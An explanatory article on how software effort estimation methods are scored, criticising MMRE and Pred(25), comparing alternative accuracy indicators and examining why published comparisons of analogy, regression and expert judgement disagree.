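# The dispute over MMRE and other accuracy indicators in software effort estimation

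## How is software effort predicted, and how is a prediction scored?

Software effort estimation means forecasting how much work a software project will take, usually before most of that work has begun. Companies rely on these forecasts to set prices, budgets and staffing. Researchers have proposed many forecasting methods since the 1960s, but they have never agreed on which is best, and published comparisons contradict one another. This may be partly because of how the methods are scored. To compare methods, a researcher has to condense each method's errors into a single number, called an accuracy indicator, and different indicators can favour different methods on the same data. The most popular indicator, the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), has drawn criticism since the early 1990s but still has defenders.

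### What is predicted, and from what

Effort is the work a project takes, measured in person-hours or person-months. It differs from duration, the calendar time a given staff needs, and it converts easily into money. *Development of a Resource Scheduling Model* (Gintner, 1986), a thesis on projects at IBM's Federal Systems Division, multiplies person-months by the company's cost for one person-month. Gintner also explains that a contractor loses the contract if its estimate is too high and reduces its profit if the estimate is too low.

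What an estimator mainly knows about a future project is roughly how big the software will be. Early formulas therefore took the form effort = a × size^b, with size in thousands of lines of code. Walston and Felix, working with IBM data, arrived at 5.2 × size^0.91, while a group at the University of Maryland arrived at 1.4 × size^0.93. The exponents nearly agree, but for a system of 50,000 lines the IBM formula gives about 183 person-months and the Maryland formula about 53. Gintner judged that the formulas of that period typically worked well for the projects they were derived from but rarely for projects elsewhere. Later work therefore relies heavily on local historical data and on testing methods on projects that were not used to develop them.

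Another drawback of lines of code is that nobody can count them until the program exists. Many later studies measure size in function points instead. A function-point count is based on what the software does for its users (the inputs, outputs and files it handles), so an analyst can make one from a specification.

The historical data sets are small, typically 10 to 100 projects according to *Reliability and Validity in Comparative Studies of Software Prediction Models* (Myrtveit, Stensrud and Shepperd, 2005). Two sets recur in this literature. The Desharnais set holds 81 Canadian projects and is named after Desharnais, who wrote a master's thesis in the late 1980s. Many researchers have tested ideas on it, including Lo and Gao (1997) in *Assessing Software Cost Estimation Models*. The Finnish set comes from a commercial scheme that helped companies estimate costs and analyse productivity,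 according to *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*. Later releases are larger, but the version that Myrtveit and colleagues used has 40 projects, two with missing data. The projects come from different companies, but one person collected the figures, which helps consistency. They range in size from 65 to 1,814 function points and in effort from 460 to 23,000 person-hours.

Data of this kind are right-skewed, with many small projects and a few very large ones, and the large ones can dominate any statistic a researcher computes. Kitchenham, MacDonell and colleagues (1999) illustrate this in *Assessing Prediction Systems* with 33 projects that Belady and Lehman gathered in the 1970s. A straight line fitted to all the projects accounts for 41% of the variation in effort, and removing three unusual projects raises the figure to 75%.

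The scatter also grows with project size. In a plot of effort against function points for the Finnish projects, large projects lie much farther from the trend than small ones. Statisticians call this heteroscedasticity, and it matters for scoring because an error of 500 hours is much more serious for a small project than for a large one.

### The prediction methods

A prediction method is any procedure that turns facts about a project into an estimate. Published comparisons usually test a regression formula against a newer machine-learning technique, such as estimation by analogy, regression trees or neural networks.

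Ordinary regression fits the line that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the actual effort minus the estimate. When the scatter grows with project size, a few big projects determine where that line goes. Log-log regression deals with this by fitting the line to the logarithms of effort and size, ln(effort) = ln(A) + B × ln(size), which is the same as effort = A × size^B. For the Finnish data, Myrtveit and colleagues obtained 5.47 × size^1.05, so effort grows almost in proportion to size. The logarithm of effort has a standard deviation of 0.79 around that curve. A project one standard deviation above the curve therefore takes 2.2 times the effort the curve gives, and a project one standard deviation below takes less than half. For a project of 1,300 function points, the curve gives about 10,200 person-hours. If the scatter on the log scale is normal, roughly two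 thirds of such projects should take between 4,600 and 22,500 person-hours.

Estimation by analogy averages the efforts of the most similar past projects, without fitting a formula. When function points are the only measure of similarity, the closest Finnish match to a 1,300-point project has 1,282 points and took 22,670 person-hours. Using that project alone gives an estimate more than twice that of the regression curve. The user chooses how many projects to average. Averaging all 38 complete projects gives an estimate of 7,573 person-hours for a new project of any size.

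In the third approach, expert judgement, professionals estimate from experience, often with no explicit procedure. Jørgensen (2007), in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy of Software*, describes 28 professionals who estimated a programming task from a short record of earlier ones. Most assumed a productivity near that of the most similar past task, near the average of five earlier tasks of the same type, or between the two. A few assumed more than 2,000 lines of code per person-month, which the record hardly supported. The actual productivity was 2,333, so the least defensible estimates turned out the most accurate, and a single outcome is therefore weak evidence of skill. Jørgensen adds that professionals often do not say whether their "estimate" is a plan, a budget, the most likely effort or the effort they have an even chance of exceeding.

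An estimate made during a real project can also influence how much effort the project takes. Jørgensen imagines a supplier who has quoted 1,000 hours for a job, finds this far too low, and saves hours by making the software less maintainable and robust. The recorded effort then ends up closer to the estimate, which makes the estimate look accurate. Comparisons on completed projects avoid this problem because the work was finished before the methods produced their estimates.

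A method looks more accurate than it is when it is tested on the projects it was fitted to, so a fair comparison uses cross-validation, which holds some projects back for testing. In leave-one-out cross-validation, a researcher removes one project, fits the method to the rest, estimates the removed project and records the error, then repeats this for every other project. The 38 complete Finnish projects therefore give 38 fits and 38 errors, which an accuracy indicator summarises. Kitchenham and colleagues suggest leave-one-out for sets of about 10 to 30 projects. For 50 to 100 projects they suggest dividing the data into several groups and holding out one group at a time, and for more than 100 they suggest a single split with two thirds of the projects used for fitting. Myrtveit and colleagues prefer leave-one-out because it is more realistic, as a company with data on relevant past projects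 would use them all to estimate the next one. However, leave-one-out is not fully realistic, because it also uses later projects to estimate earlier ones.

### The accuracy indicators

Here, y is a project's actual effort, ŷ is the estimate and n is the number of projects. Much of the dispute is about what to divide the error by.

The magnitude of relative error (MRE) divides it by the actual:

MRE = |y − ŷ| / y

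A project that took 100 hours has an MRE of 0.20 whether the estimate was 80 or 120. MMRE is the mean of these values:

MMRE = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / y

Other forecasting fields call MMRE the mean absolute percentage error, or MAPE. Jørgensen knows of no other field that uses the term MMRE, and suspects that the separate vocabulary helped cut software researchers off from a large literature on forecast accuracy. The median MRE uses the middle value instead of the mean, which keeps a few very inaccurate estimates from dominating the score.

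Pred(25) counts hits. If k of the n estimates have an MRE of 0.25 or less, then

Pred(25) = k / n

and here a higher value is better. The indicator is blind to the size of a miss. As Kitchenham and colleagues point out, an estimate that is 26% out and one that is 260% out count the same.

The mean absolute residual (MAR), also called mean absolute error, divides by nothing:

MAR = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ|

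Its value is in hours or months, and errors on large projects usually make up most of it.

Two other indicators keep the idea of relative error but change the denominator. The mean magnitude of error relative to the estimate (MMER) uses the estimate:

MMER = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / ŷ

Kitchenham and colleagues argue for this denominator from the position of someone planning a project. That person has an estimate and no actual, and wants to know how far from the estimate the actual may end up. The mean balanced relative error (MBRE), which Miyazaki and colleagues proposed in the early 1990s, uses whichever of the two figures is smaller:

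MBRE = (1/n) × Σ |y − ŷ| / min(y, ŷ)

The balanced error was meant to treat estimates that are too high and too low alike. An estimate of double the actual effort has an MRE of 1, but an estimate of half the actual has an MRE of only 0.5, so MMRE favors methods that estimate low. The balanced error is 1 in both cases. Lo and Gao thought this overcorrects. An estimate 95% below the actual, which they did not consider unusual, has a balanced error of 19, and one such project can dominate the mean.

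### One example, several verdicts

Suppose three projects took 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. Method A estimated 20, 100 and 1,000. Method B estimated 10, 100 and 500. Each method was exactly right on two projects and off by a factor of two on the third.

| Indicator | Method A | Method B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 0.33 | 0.17 | B |
| Median MRE | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Pred(25) | 67% | 67% | tie |
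| MAR | 3.3 hours | 166.7 hours | A |
| MMER | 0.17 | 0.33 | A |
| MBRE | 0.33 | 0.33 | tie |

B scores better on MMRE because its error of 500 hours is half of the actual 1,000, while A's error of 10 hours equals the actual 10. Dividing by the estimate instead reverses the order, because A's relative error becomes 10/20 and B's becomes 500/500. Both estimates are off by a factor of two, so they score the same on MBRE, and both count as misses under Pred(25).

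For a company that has to pay for all three projects, A is clearly the more useful method, because its estimates add up to 1,120 hours against an actual total of 1,110, while B's add up to 610. Absolute error may not always be the right thing to average, though. Lo and Gao argue that large projects are harder to estimate closely, so an indicator that ignores size penalizes a method for errors that are modest in proportion. The Finnish data support the concern that large projects can dominate the average. A 10% error on the largest project is 2,300 person-hours, five times the entire effort of the smallest. A method could be hopeless on small projects with little effect on its MAR, which is a serious defect in the indicator for a company whose work is mostly small projects.

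### How MMRE became the standard

MMRE and Pred(25) owe their position to a 1986 textbook, *Software engineering metrics and models*, by Conte, Dunsmore and Shen. According to Kitchenham and colleagues, Conte, Dunsmore and Shen applied several criteria to four prediction models, found that the criteria were often "not in agreement", and left researchers to weigh them. MMRE together with Pred(25) seemed the most suitable choice because there was no accepted standard. By the time Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues wrote in 2001, almost the whole research community relied on MMRE, and to a lesser extent on Pred. In *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*, Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl (2022) still described MMRE as a frequent choice for comparing both models and professionals.

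MMRE appealed to people partly out of habit, but its users also claimed several advantages for it, which Myrtveit and colleagues list. It has no units, so a study in person-hours and a study in person-months can report comparable figures. It is supposed to be independent of project size, so that an error of one person-month on a project of ten person-months counts the same as an error of ten on a project of a hundred. It is also supposed to allow comparison across data sets and all kinds of prediction methods, from regression formulas to neural networks. Such a common measure would be very useful in a field where data sets are small and scattered.

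The claim that MMRE is independent of units follows directly from its formula. Whether it is independent of project size is an empirical question, and an important one, because *A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size* treats the absence of any correlation between MRE and size as a necessary condition for MMRE to be meaningful. Myrtveit and colleagues thought that this claim seemed to hold, but rejected the other two based on simulations. Comparing MMRE across data sets is doubtful even without a simulation, because removing the units does not remove differences in difficulty. A method with an MMRE of 0.5 on erratic projects may be better than one with an MMRE of 0.3 on nearly identical projects.

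The same objection applies to the fixed pass marks that came with the two indicators. By custom, a good method has a Pred(25) of at least 0.75 and an MMRE of at most 0.25 or, in some versions, 0.20. Myrtveit and colleagues cite the 1986 book for 0.25, while Jørgensen says that writers frequently credit 0.20 to Conte and colleagues. He checked their 1985 article for support for the marks and found no studies or arguments, only assertions, including that "most researchers" had concluded that 0.75 was an acceptable level for Pred(25). He did not check the book, but he calls the values arbitrary and believes they have lowered the quality of the studies that adopted them. He thinks acceptable accuracy depends partly on how accurate the alternatives are in the same setting.

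Lo and Gao had already remarked that methods seldom reach the Pred(25) mark in practice, and the Finnish figures suggest why. Suppose that effort around the regression curve is log-normally distributed, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal distribution, with the standard deviation of 0.79 on the log scale that Myrtveit and colleagues found. Then even someone who knew the true curve exactly, but knew only the size of each project, could place at most about 25% of estimates within a quarter of the actual effort. Reaching 75% would require enough additional information to cut that standard deviation to about 0.22.

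## Which comparisons of prediction methods disagreed?

By the mid-2000s, researchers had compared prediction methods often enough for reviewers to count the results. Three reviews each addressed a different question, and none produced a settled answer.

Mair and Shepperd's 2005 review covers 20 studies that tried both regression and estimation by analogy. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) includes 15 studies that compared formal models with expert judgement. *Cross versus Within-Company Cost Estimation Studies* (Kitchenham, Mendes and Travassos, 2007) covers ten papers on whether a company needs models built on its own past projects or can rely on data from other companies. Seven of those papers had independent results.

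| Question | Studies | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy or regression? | 20 | 9 for analogy, 7 for regression, 4 indifferent |
| Experts or models? | 15 | 5 for experts, 5 for models, 5 no difference |
| Local or cross-company data? | 7 | 4 for local data, 3 no significant difference |

The counts are open to dispute. In the same year, *Comparing Local and Global Software Effort Estimation Models* (MacDonell and Shepperd, 2007) reviewed ten studies of the local-data question and classed three as supporting data from many companies, whereas the table above shows none supporting it.

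Menzies and Shepperd (2012), in *Special issue on repeatable results in software engineering prediction*, call this pattern conclusion instability. They treat a study's conclusion as a preference, such as "B is better than A". Conclusions are unstable when these preferences have no consistent order, either because two studies rank A and B in opposite ways, or because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They also treat each study as an estimate, from a sample of projects, of how the methods would compare over a larger population. Bias can push these estimates in the same direction every time, and variance can scatter them from one study to the next.

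### Studies that reached opposite conclusions

In an influential 1997 study, Shepperd and Schofield found that analogy did as well as regression or better on all nine data sets they tested, which held 275 projects in total. They wrote a tool called ANGEL to automate the search for similar projects, and compared it with stepwise regression, which adds and drops predictors according to how much they help. They used only facts available at the start of a project, and scored the estimates with MMRE and Pred(25) under leave-one-out cross-validation.

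Looking back in *Estimating software project effort using analogies* (2025), Shepperd describes the study's reasoning as something like a vote count. The study noted which method was ahead in each of 18 comparisons, from nine data sets and two indicators, without confidence intervals or any measure of how much the advantage mattered. At least one of the nine results is fragile. In *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (2012), Shepperd and MacDonell found that the preference on a set of 18 telecoms projects reversed when they tested the residuals instead.

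In *A controlled experiment to assess the benefits of estimating with analogy*, Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999) tried to replicate the claim that analogy beats regression. They had 68 experienced practitioners each estimate one project from a set of 48 industrial projects involving off-the-shelf software, and tested the effect of giving them an analogy tool or a regression model. In a later paper with Shepperd, Myrtveit and Stensrud cite the experiment as a case where regression was superior, but also as a demonstration of rank reversal, so the verdict depended partly on the indicator. The experiment also tested the estimates people made with a tool, whereas Shepperd and Schofield had tested a tool on its own.

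Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1998) followed the 1997 design more closely in *An Assessment and Comparison of Common Software Cost Estimation Modeling Techniques*. They had no human estimators and measured similarity with ANGEL's distance formula. Their data were 206 business projects from 26 Finnish companies, from the same commercial scheme as the smaller Finnish set described earlier. They used cross-validation and scored the methods by mean and median MRE. The techniques did not differ significantly, except that analogy appeared to be less accurate.

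Both studies used cross-validation and relative error, so a change of indicator cannot fully explain why they disagree. But they used somewhat different versions of analogy. ANGEL tries every combination of project characteristics and keeps the one that works best. With 19 characteristics there are about 524,000 combinations, which was too much computation for Briand and colleagues, so they used a statistical test to choose the characteristics. They also fitted regression in a curved form to allow for the growing scatter. Analogy may therefore have been at a disadvantage in their study that it did not have in 1997.

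Regression trees have a similarly mixed record. A regression tree sorts projects into groups by a series of conditions and bases its estimate for a new project on the group it falls into. Myrtveit and colleagues cite some studies that found trees better than regression and others that found the reverse. On the Finnish data, one method had a lower average error, but the difference was not statistically significant, so whether a reviewer would call that method better depends on whether they require significance.

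A third disagreement concerns neural networks, flexible models that learn their own formula from the data. Briand and colleagues summarize two studies. In Finnie and colleagues' study of 299 projects from 17 organizations, neural networks beat analogy, and analogy beat several regression models. In Jørgensen's study of 100 maintenance projects, the most accurate methods were two regression models and a hybrid that included regression. This contradiction is weaker than the one over analogy, because forecasting maintenance work may be a different problem from forecasting new development.

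### Rival explanations

Researchers have offered several explanations for the contradictions, and more than one may be true.

Comparisons may disagree because researchers differ in their skill with the methods. Myrtveit and colleagues note that many techniques need considerable expertise, and that a badly performed study "can arrive at any conclusion". If skill is the main cause, the winning method should depend more on the research team than on the data, and the disagreement should shrink when specialists set up every method. Small choices in the setup can also matter. Menzies and Shepperd describe a comparison of 90 methods in which one that relied on the most similar past projects moved by at least 50 places in the ranking when the researchers changed only how they prepared the data, either taking logarithms or sorting the values into three bins.

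The studies comparing experts with models also suggest that unequal preparation affects the result. Jørgensen found that the experts were more accurate in all four experiments where nobody had adjusted the model to the organization. Adjusted models did as well as the experts or better in the four experiments that used them. But three of those four used students as the experts, and the other gave professionals project information in what seems to have been an unfamiliar format. The even split may therefore reflect which side had the relevant local knowledge more than how accurate experts and models are in general.

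If the comparisons disagreed because of chance in small data sets, their results should scatter around a common answer, and larger studies should agree more often. Menzies and Shepperd illustrate the problem with COCOMO, a well-known cost formula that adjusts the estimate for factors such as the programmers' capability. Researchers refitted it to 20 random samples, each containing about two thirds of the same NASA data set. The fitted coefficients varied widely, and in five cases the sign changed from positive to negative. This shows how weakly such data constrain what a method learns, although it concerns the model's coefficients and not its accuracy.

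The studies may disagree because each is right about its own kind of project. For example, analogy could do well where projects fall into distinct clusters, and regression where effort rises steadily with size. If so, new samples of the same kind of project should keep favouring the same method, and larger samples should make the disagreement clearer. This is hard to check because, as Shepperd and MacDonell complain, researchers seldom say whether their conclusions apply to all projects, large ones or some other group. Most have also tested too few data sets to find out. In a sample of ten estimation studies, Menzies and Shepperd found only one that used more than one data set.

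Menzies and Shepperd remark that papers proposing a new method all seem to report that it beats earlier ones. They do not suspect dishonesty, since researchers naturally spend more time debugging and tuning their own method than its rivals. If this bias explains the contradictions, methods should do best in their inventors' papers and lose their advantage when others test them. It should also help if one team runs the methods and a second analyses the results without knowing which method produced them. Shepperd now says it is "undeniable" that he and Schofield had a preferred outcome in 1997, though he describes the bias as subconscious.

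Some evidence suggests that this bias is not overwhelming. In *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort*, an update of the 2004 review, Jørgensen (2007) identified eight studies in which the people who built a model also evaluated it against experts. The experts were still more accurate on average in five of them. However, Jørgensen warns that researchers may not have published studies in which their own model did worse than the experts.

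**Faulty measurement.** The indicator itself may be misleading. If so, rescoring the same estimates with a different indicator should change which method ranks best, which the other four explanations do not predict. Such reversals do occur, including in the experiment by Myrtveit and Stensrud. Collecting more projects will not fix an indicator that systematically rewards one type of error. Cross-validation on one data set may also be unreliable, as Myrtveit and colleagues concluded from simulations.

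The choice of accuracy indicator can also distort comparisons between models and experts. Most models treat overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. Jørgensen suggests that experts may try harder to avoid overestimates, because these can lead to inefficient work. An indicator that does not penalize overestimates more heavily would then understate how well the experts did what they were trying to do.

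### What a count of votes leaves out

All of these explanations predict mixed results, so mixed results are not evidence for one over another. Vote counting records only which method won each comparison. It leaves out how large the advantage was, how many projects the study had, where they came from, which indicator was used and who ran the test. *Applying meta analytical procedures to software engineering experiments* says that vote counting is uncommon because it ignores study size.

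The votes do not all concern the accuracy of effort estimates. One of Jørgensen's 15 studies compared students with a computer system at identifying inputs for an estimation model, and it counts as a draw. Another tested how well maintainers predicted unexpected problems, and it counts as a win for models.

Weighting studies by size can considerably change how experts and models compare. In the 2007 update, which covered 16 studies, experts had the better average accuracy in ten and models in six. Jørgensen then weighted the 12 studies that reported mean relative error by their number of observations. The average error was 99% for experts and 107% for models. Without one laboratory study that had very inaccurate estimates, both figures were 78%.

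The unit of counting also matters. Shepperd sets the 9–7–4 result beside a later review by Idri and colleagues, who covered 65 studies of analogy published up to 2012. They found 36 results favouring analogy over regression, 4 favouring regression and none undecided. They counted each combination of study and data set separately, so a paper with nine data sets could add nine results. Shepperd takes the two reviews together as some evidence that analogy is competitive. The lopsided count could reflect a real advantage, but it could also reflect researcher bias if many of the papers came from people developing new versions of analogy.

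Split votes are also likely when one method really is better but only slightly. Suppose that two methods' errors differ from project to project, and that method A's average advantage is a tenth of the standard deviation of those differences. In a study of n independent projects, the chance that A comes out ahead is roughly

P(A ahead) = Φ(0.1 × √n)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 40 projects this is 74%. Twenty such studies would split about 15 to 5 on average, and about one time in eight A would win no more than 12 of them. If the advantage were half a standard deviation, A would win practically every time. With skewed effort data the normal approximation is rough, but the point does not depend on the exact figures.

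If each study declared a winner only when the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, then with the same small advantage, about 90% of the studies would report no difference. In Mair and Shepperd's tally, 16 of the 20 studies favoured one side or the other. This suggests either that many of them named winners without requiring much evidence, as Shepperd and Schofield did, or that larger real differences go in opposite directions on different data.

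The tally does not show which of these possibilities is correct. Analogy won nine of 16 studies, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 80% for its chance of winning a given study. That range assumes that the studies are independent, but researchers often reuse the same data. Briand and colleagues mention two studies that used the same two data sets but divided them differently into projects for fitting and projects for testing, so their results were not directly comparable.

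If small samples were the only problem, a better remedy would be a meta-analysis, which combines effect sizes instead of counting winners. Myrtveit and colleagues argue that a meta-analysis cannot make up for unsound procedures in the studies it combines, so researchers should first check whether those procedures are reliable. The accuracy indicator is a sensible place to start, because a researcher can change it while keeping the projects, methods and estimates the same.

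## What do MMRE and Pred(25) measure?

MMRE and Pred(25) use the same relative errors but can rank methods differently. In *What accuracy statistics really measure*, Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) argued that this happens because neither indicator measures accuracy. They said MMRE instead measures how widely a method's errors spread, and Pred(25) measures how sharply they peak. They were right that the two indicators respond to different features of the errors, but neither "spread" nor "peak" describes those features well.

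### The ratio behind both indicators

The argument starts from the ratio of the estimate to the actual effort:

z = ŷ / y

A perfect estimate has a z of 1, an estimate of double the actual has a z of 2, and an estimate of half the actual has a z of 0.5. Since |y − ŷ| / y equals |z − 1|, a project's MRE is the distance of z from 1. It follows that

MMRE = (1/n) × Σ |z − 1|

Pred(25) = the share of projects with z between 0.75 and 1.25

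The argument so far is algebra and holds for any data, but the next step adds assumptions about z. If z has a mean of 1, MMRE is the average distance of z from its mean, a standard measure of spread. If z also follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, MMRE approaches σ × √(2/π), or about 0.80σ, as the number of projects grows. Kitchenham and colleagues conclude that MMRE estimates the spread of z and that it is "incorrect to refer to it as a measure of prediction accuracy". They regard z itself as the measure of accuracy because it has a known best value and shows whether a method estimates too high or too low.

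For Pred(25), they compare a normal distribution of z with a more peaked one. The peaked distribution has more values close to the center, so more of them lie between 0.75 and 1.25 and Pred(25) is higher. They therefore call Pred(25) a measure of kurtosis, which textbooks have often described as peakedness, although they grant that kurtosis is not usually calculated this way. One method's z values can have a smaller spread than another's but a flatter peak. MMRE then gives the better score to the first method and Pred(25) gives it to the second, even though both indicators are working as they should.

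### A reversal on the Desharnais data

The paper illustrates this with the 81 Desharnais projects and three models that predict effort from function points: ordinary least squares, median regression (which minimizes the sum of absolute residuals), and log-log regression with the estimates converted back to hours. The researchers fitted and scored each model on all 81 projects, without cross-validation.

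| Method | MMRE | Pred(25) | Mean z | Median z | Standard deviation of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.697 | 42% | 1.463 | 1.045 | 1.289 |
| Median regression | 0.652 | 42% | 1.384 | 1.000 | 1.206 |
| Log-log regression | 0.599 | 37% | 1.251 | 0.904 | 1.090 |

The log model has the best MMRE of the three and the worst Pred(25), but its deficit on Pred(25) is small. Pred(25) values of 37% and 42% correspond to 30 and 34 of the 81 projects, so the ranking depends on four projects. A net difference of four cannot be significant at the 5% level in an exact paired test of hits and misses.

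The averages of z partly reflect how each model was fitted. Median regression produces as many overestimates as underestimates, so its median z is 1. Log-log regression makes the logarithm of z average zero, so its geometric mean z is 1. Least squares makes the residuals add up to zero, but this does not determine any average of z. Kitchenham and colleagues admit it is unclear whether median regression is best because its median z is exactly 1 or the log model is best because its mean z is closest to 1.

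A blind experiment in the same researchers' 1999 working paper shows how strong this effect is. Pickard simulated four data sets of 31 projects each and fitted three kinds of regression to each set: least squares, median regression and robust regression, which ignores severe outliers and gives moderate ones less weight. Kitchenham then received tables of the indicator values without being told which technique or data set they came from. She identified all three techniques correctly but only two of the four data sets. A good score may therefore mean only that the indicator resembles the criterion used to fit the model.

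The researchers also tested the differences on the Desharnais data for statistical significance. They used a paired t test, which compares two methods' errors project by project, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and handles skewed data better. On the MREs, the log model was significantly better than the other two in both tests, and median regression was significantly better than least squares. On the absolute residuals, there were no significant differences in either test.

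Both analyses used the same projects, estimates and tests, and differed only in whether the researchers divided each error by the actual effort. Dividing cannot change which of two methods came closer on a project, because both errors have the same divisor. It only changes how much each project counts. A sign test, which counts the projects on which each method came closer, must therefore give the same result for MREs and absolute residuals. The researchers tried one and found no significant difference, which they attributed to the test's low power. They may be right, but the log model's significant advantage still depends on the extra weight that relative error gives to small projects.

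### Problems with the two labels

The argument's weakest assumption is that z is normal with a mean of 1. An estimate can be many times too high, but z cannot fall below zero. If z were normal around 1 and MMRE were 0.5, more than 5% of the estimates would be negative. Kitchenham and colleagues acknowledge that z is skewed, so they recommend methods that do not assume normality.

The mean of z need not be 1 either, even for a method whose errors cancel out. Suppose two projects took 10 and 100 hours and the estimates were 20 and 90. The residuals add up to zero, but the z values are 2 and 0.9, with a mean of 1.45. Least squares on the Desharnais data similarly gives a mean z of 1.463.

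When z is not centered on 1, MMRE mixes spread with bias. If a method always estimates exactly double the actual effort, z has no spread, but MMRE is 1. Kitchenham and colleagues recognize this case and point out that a user could correct such a consistent bias, so a method with a poor MMRE may be better than it looks. But the case also undermines their description of MMRE as a measure of spread. MMRE is the average distance of z from 1, its value for a perfect estimate. This is a reasonable definition of inaccuracy, even if it treats overestimates and underestimates unequally.

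The case for calling Pred(25) a measure of kurtosis is weaker still. All normal distributions have the same kurtosis, but their Pred(25) values can differ enormously:

| Distribution of z | Pred(25) |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.2 | 79% |
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 0.6 | 32% |
| Normal, mean 1.5, standard deviation 0.2 | 11% |

Pred(25) therefore depends on bias and spread as well as shape. Kurtosis reflects how extreme a distribution's tails are and reveals almost nothing about its peak, as Westfall (2014) shows in *Kurtosis as Peakedness, 1905-2014. R.I.P*. Pred(25) ignores how extreme the tails are, since it counts any estimate more than 25% out as a miss. It is better described by its definition, the share of estimates within 25% of the actual effort.

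The normal model also cannot explain the rank reversal. If z were normal around 1 for every method, both indicators would depend only on σ. A smaller σ would improve both, so they would always agree on the ranking. Given the three MMREs in the Desharnais results, the model implies a Pred(25) of about 23% for least squares, 24% for median regression and 26% for the log model, far below the actual 42%, 42% and 37%. More estimates are close to the actual effort than the model implies, while a few large overestimates raise MMRE. This supports the paper's main point, because those overestimates affect MMRE in proportion to their size but count as ordinary misses in Pred(25).

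The paper's illustration of the normal model contains an error. For an MMRE of 0.5, the paper calculates a standard deviation of 0.3989 and concludes that 46 of 100 projects should be within 25%. That standard deviation is impossible, because it is smaller than the average distance from the mean, which is 0.5. The paper divides 0.5 by √(π/2), or 1.2533, when it should multiply. The correct standard deviation is about 0.63, so only about 31% of projects should be within 25%. Kitchenham and colleagues did not correct this error in the journal version, which also prints the conversion factor as √(π/2) instead of √(2/π).

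The error affects the comparison between the customary pass marks, a Pred(25) of 75% and an MMRE of 0.25, but not the Desharnais figures, which come straight from the data. The 1999 working paper makes the same mistake and concludes that a Pred(25) of 75% corresponds to a mean error of 0.27 relative to the estimate, which would make the two pass marks almost equivalent. The correct figure is about 0.17. Under the normal model, a method that only just passes on MMRE would have a Pred(25) of about 57%, well short of 75%.

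### Boxplots and errors relative to the estimate

Kitchenham and colleagues recommend that researchers publish boxplots of z or of the residuals, along with statistical tests, instead of relying on one or two summary numbers. A boxplot shows the middle half of the values as a box, with the median marked inside it, lines for the tails and separate points for outliers. In a boxplot of z, a median far from 1 indicates bias, a long box and long tails indicate a wide spread, and a median near one end of the box indicates skew.

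On the Desharnais data, the boxplots of z make the log model look slightly better than the others, because its box is shorter and its outliers are less extreme. They also reveal that it underestimates more often, which MMRE does not show. A company can use such a plot to put a range around a new estimate, which a threshold such as "MMRE of at most 0.25" does not provide. If half of a method's past z values lay between 0.7 and 1.5, then for a new estimate of 1,000 hours, the corresponding range for the actual effort is 1,000/1.5 to 1,000/0.7, or about 670 to 1,430 hours.

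Boxplots do not settle which method is best, though. Readers still have to decide how much bias they would accept for a smaller spread and whether to use z or the residuals. The significance tests show how much that second choice can matter. Kitchenham and colleagues leave both options open, but note that the residuals are more symmetric. They add that underestimates, which MMRE penalizes less than overestimates, usually do more harm. Jørgensen gives the example of a project estimated at 1,000 hours. The MRE is 0.67 if the project takes 3,000 hours and 0.69 if it takes 590, so by this measure the overestimate is less accurate than the underestimate.

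Kitchenham and colleagues' preference for dividing by the estimate, as MMER does, amounts to replacing z with its inverse, actual/estimate. It matches the usual statistical practice of plotting residuals against predicted values. But the change can reverse a ranking without improving it, as the 1999 working paper's results for the 33 Belady and Lehman projects show:

| Method | MMRE | MMER | Pred(25) | Median z |
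|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.42 | 0.65 | 12% | 1.86 |
| Robust regression | 0.58 | 0.85 | 33% | 1.09 |
| Median regression | 0.86 | 0.92 | 30% | 1.00 |

Least squares has the worst MMRE and the best MMER. At least half of its estimates are too high by 86% or more, and only 12% are within 25% of the actual effort. Few planners would choose it over robust regression. Its MMER is good because MMER divides each error by the estimate, so a high estimate makes the denominator large. In the simulated data set that combined skew with outliers, the ranking of the three regression techniques by MMER was the reverse of their ranking by MMRE. MMER has a bias of its own, though someone may have good reason to care about errors relative to the estimate.

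The advice influenced later work, but researchers often added the new analyses without dropping the old indicators. *Model tree based adaption strategy for software effort estimation by analogy* (2017) reports boxplots of absolute residuals and Wilcoxon tests alongside MMRE and Pred(25). *Fuzzy Model Tree For Early Effort Estimation* (2017) repeats the 2001 guide to reading boxplots almost word for word, but lists only MRE-based indicators as performance measures. The extra plots and tests help readers who examine them, but studies that still use MMRE to choose the best method have the same problem as before.

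### Does relative error depend on project size?

MMRE is supposed to be independent of project size. If relative errors were systematically larger on small projects, MMRE would partly reflect the mix of project sizes in a data set. Stensrud, Foss, Kitchenham and Myrtveit examined this on five data sets, including the Finnish one. In two conference papers they plotted MRE against actual effort and found a negative correlation, so larger projects seemed to have smaller relative errors. In *A Further Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between MRE and Project Size* (2003), they plotted MRE against predicted effort instead, and the results suggested that MRE and size were uncorrelated.

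The choice of axis can produce this difference. Suppose a method estimates 100 hours for two projects and 1,000 hours for two others. In each pair, one project takes half the estimated effort and the other takes twice as much as estimated.

| Estimate (hours) | Actual (hours) | MRE | Overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1.0 | −50% |
| 100 | 200 | 0.5 | +100% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 1.0 | −50% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 | +100% |

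The method is equally reliable for small and large estimates. The average MRE is 0.75 in each pair, so MRE has zero correlation with the estimate, but its correlation with actual effort is about −0.53. On a plot of MRE against actual effort, a project that takes less effort than expected appears further left, and its MRE is higher because the denominator is smaller. A project that takes more effort than expected appears further right, and its MRE stays below 1. The plot therefore slopes downward even though size has no effect on how well the method predicts.

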